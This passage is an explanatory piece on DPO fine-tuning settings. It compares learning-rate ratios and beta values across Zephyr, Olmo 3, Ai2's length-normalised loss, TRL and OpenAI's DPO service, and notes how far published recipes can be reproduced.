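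These recipes also fall outside the range Hugging Face suggests trying, which is a DPO learning rate 5 to 20 times lower than the SFT rate. Zephyr's DPO rate was 40 times lower, Olmo 3 Instruct's was 80 times lower, and the 7B Think model's was 625 times lower. These ratios are only a rough comparison because the SFT and DPO stages used very different batch sizes.

Ai2's training code uses the length-normalised loss by default, according to its documentation, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, so β values can't be copied directly between it and tools that use the standard loss. With 500-token answers, a β of 0.1 in Ai2's default loss is equivalent to about 0.0002 in the standard one, which leaves almost no pull towards the reference model. The opposite mistake is to use β = 5 with the standard loss. *Alignment Pretraining* may have done this, because it took β = 5 from Olmo 3 but trained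 with Hugging Face's TRL library, which uses the standard loss unless the developer selects another.

Ai2's code also computes the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and removes that model from memory. This works only while the pairs and the reference stay fixed, so iterative DPO would have to recompute them each round. Ai2 used the published scripts to retrain the Tülu 3 8B model and two OLMo 2 models, and got roughly the original scores. It attributes the small differences partly to random seeds. The recipes are therefore repeatable, but nobody has shown that they are optimal.

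### What closed developers leave out

Developers of closed models generally don't publish settings like these for their flagship models. Outsiders usually can't tell whether such a model had a DPO stage, how many rounds it lasted, or whether the reference model changed between rounds.

Customers who train a closed model still see only some of the settings. *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (2026) used OpenAI's DPO service to train GPT-4.1 mini on 438 pairs for three epochs, with β at 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. The paper reports the inverse of each value, so its larger numbers mean a weaker pull towards the reference. The service lets customers adjust the learning rate only through a multiplier on a base rate that OpenAI chooses, and the paper set this multiplier to 1. A customer can therefore repeat the run on the same service but can't carry its learning rate over to an open model.
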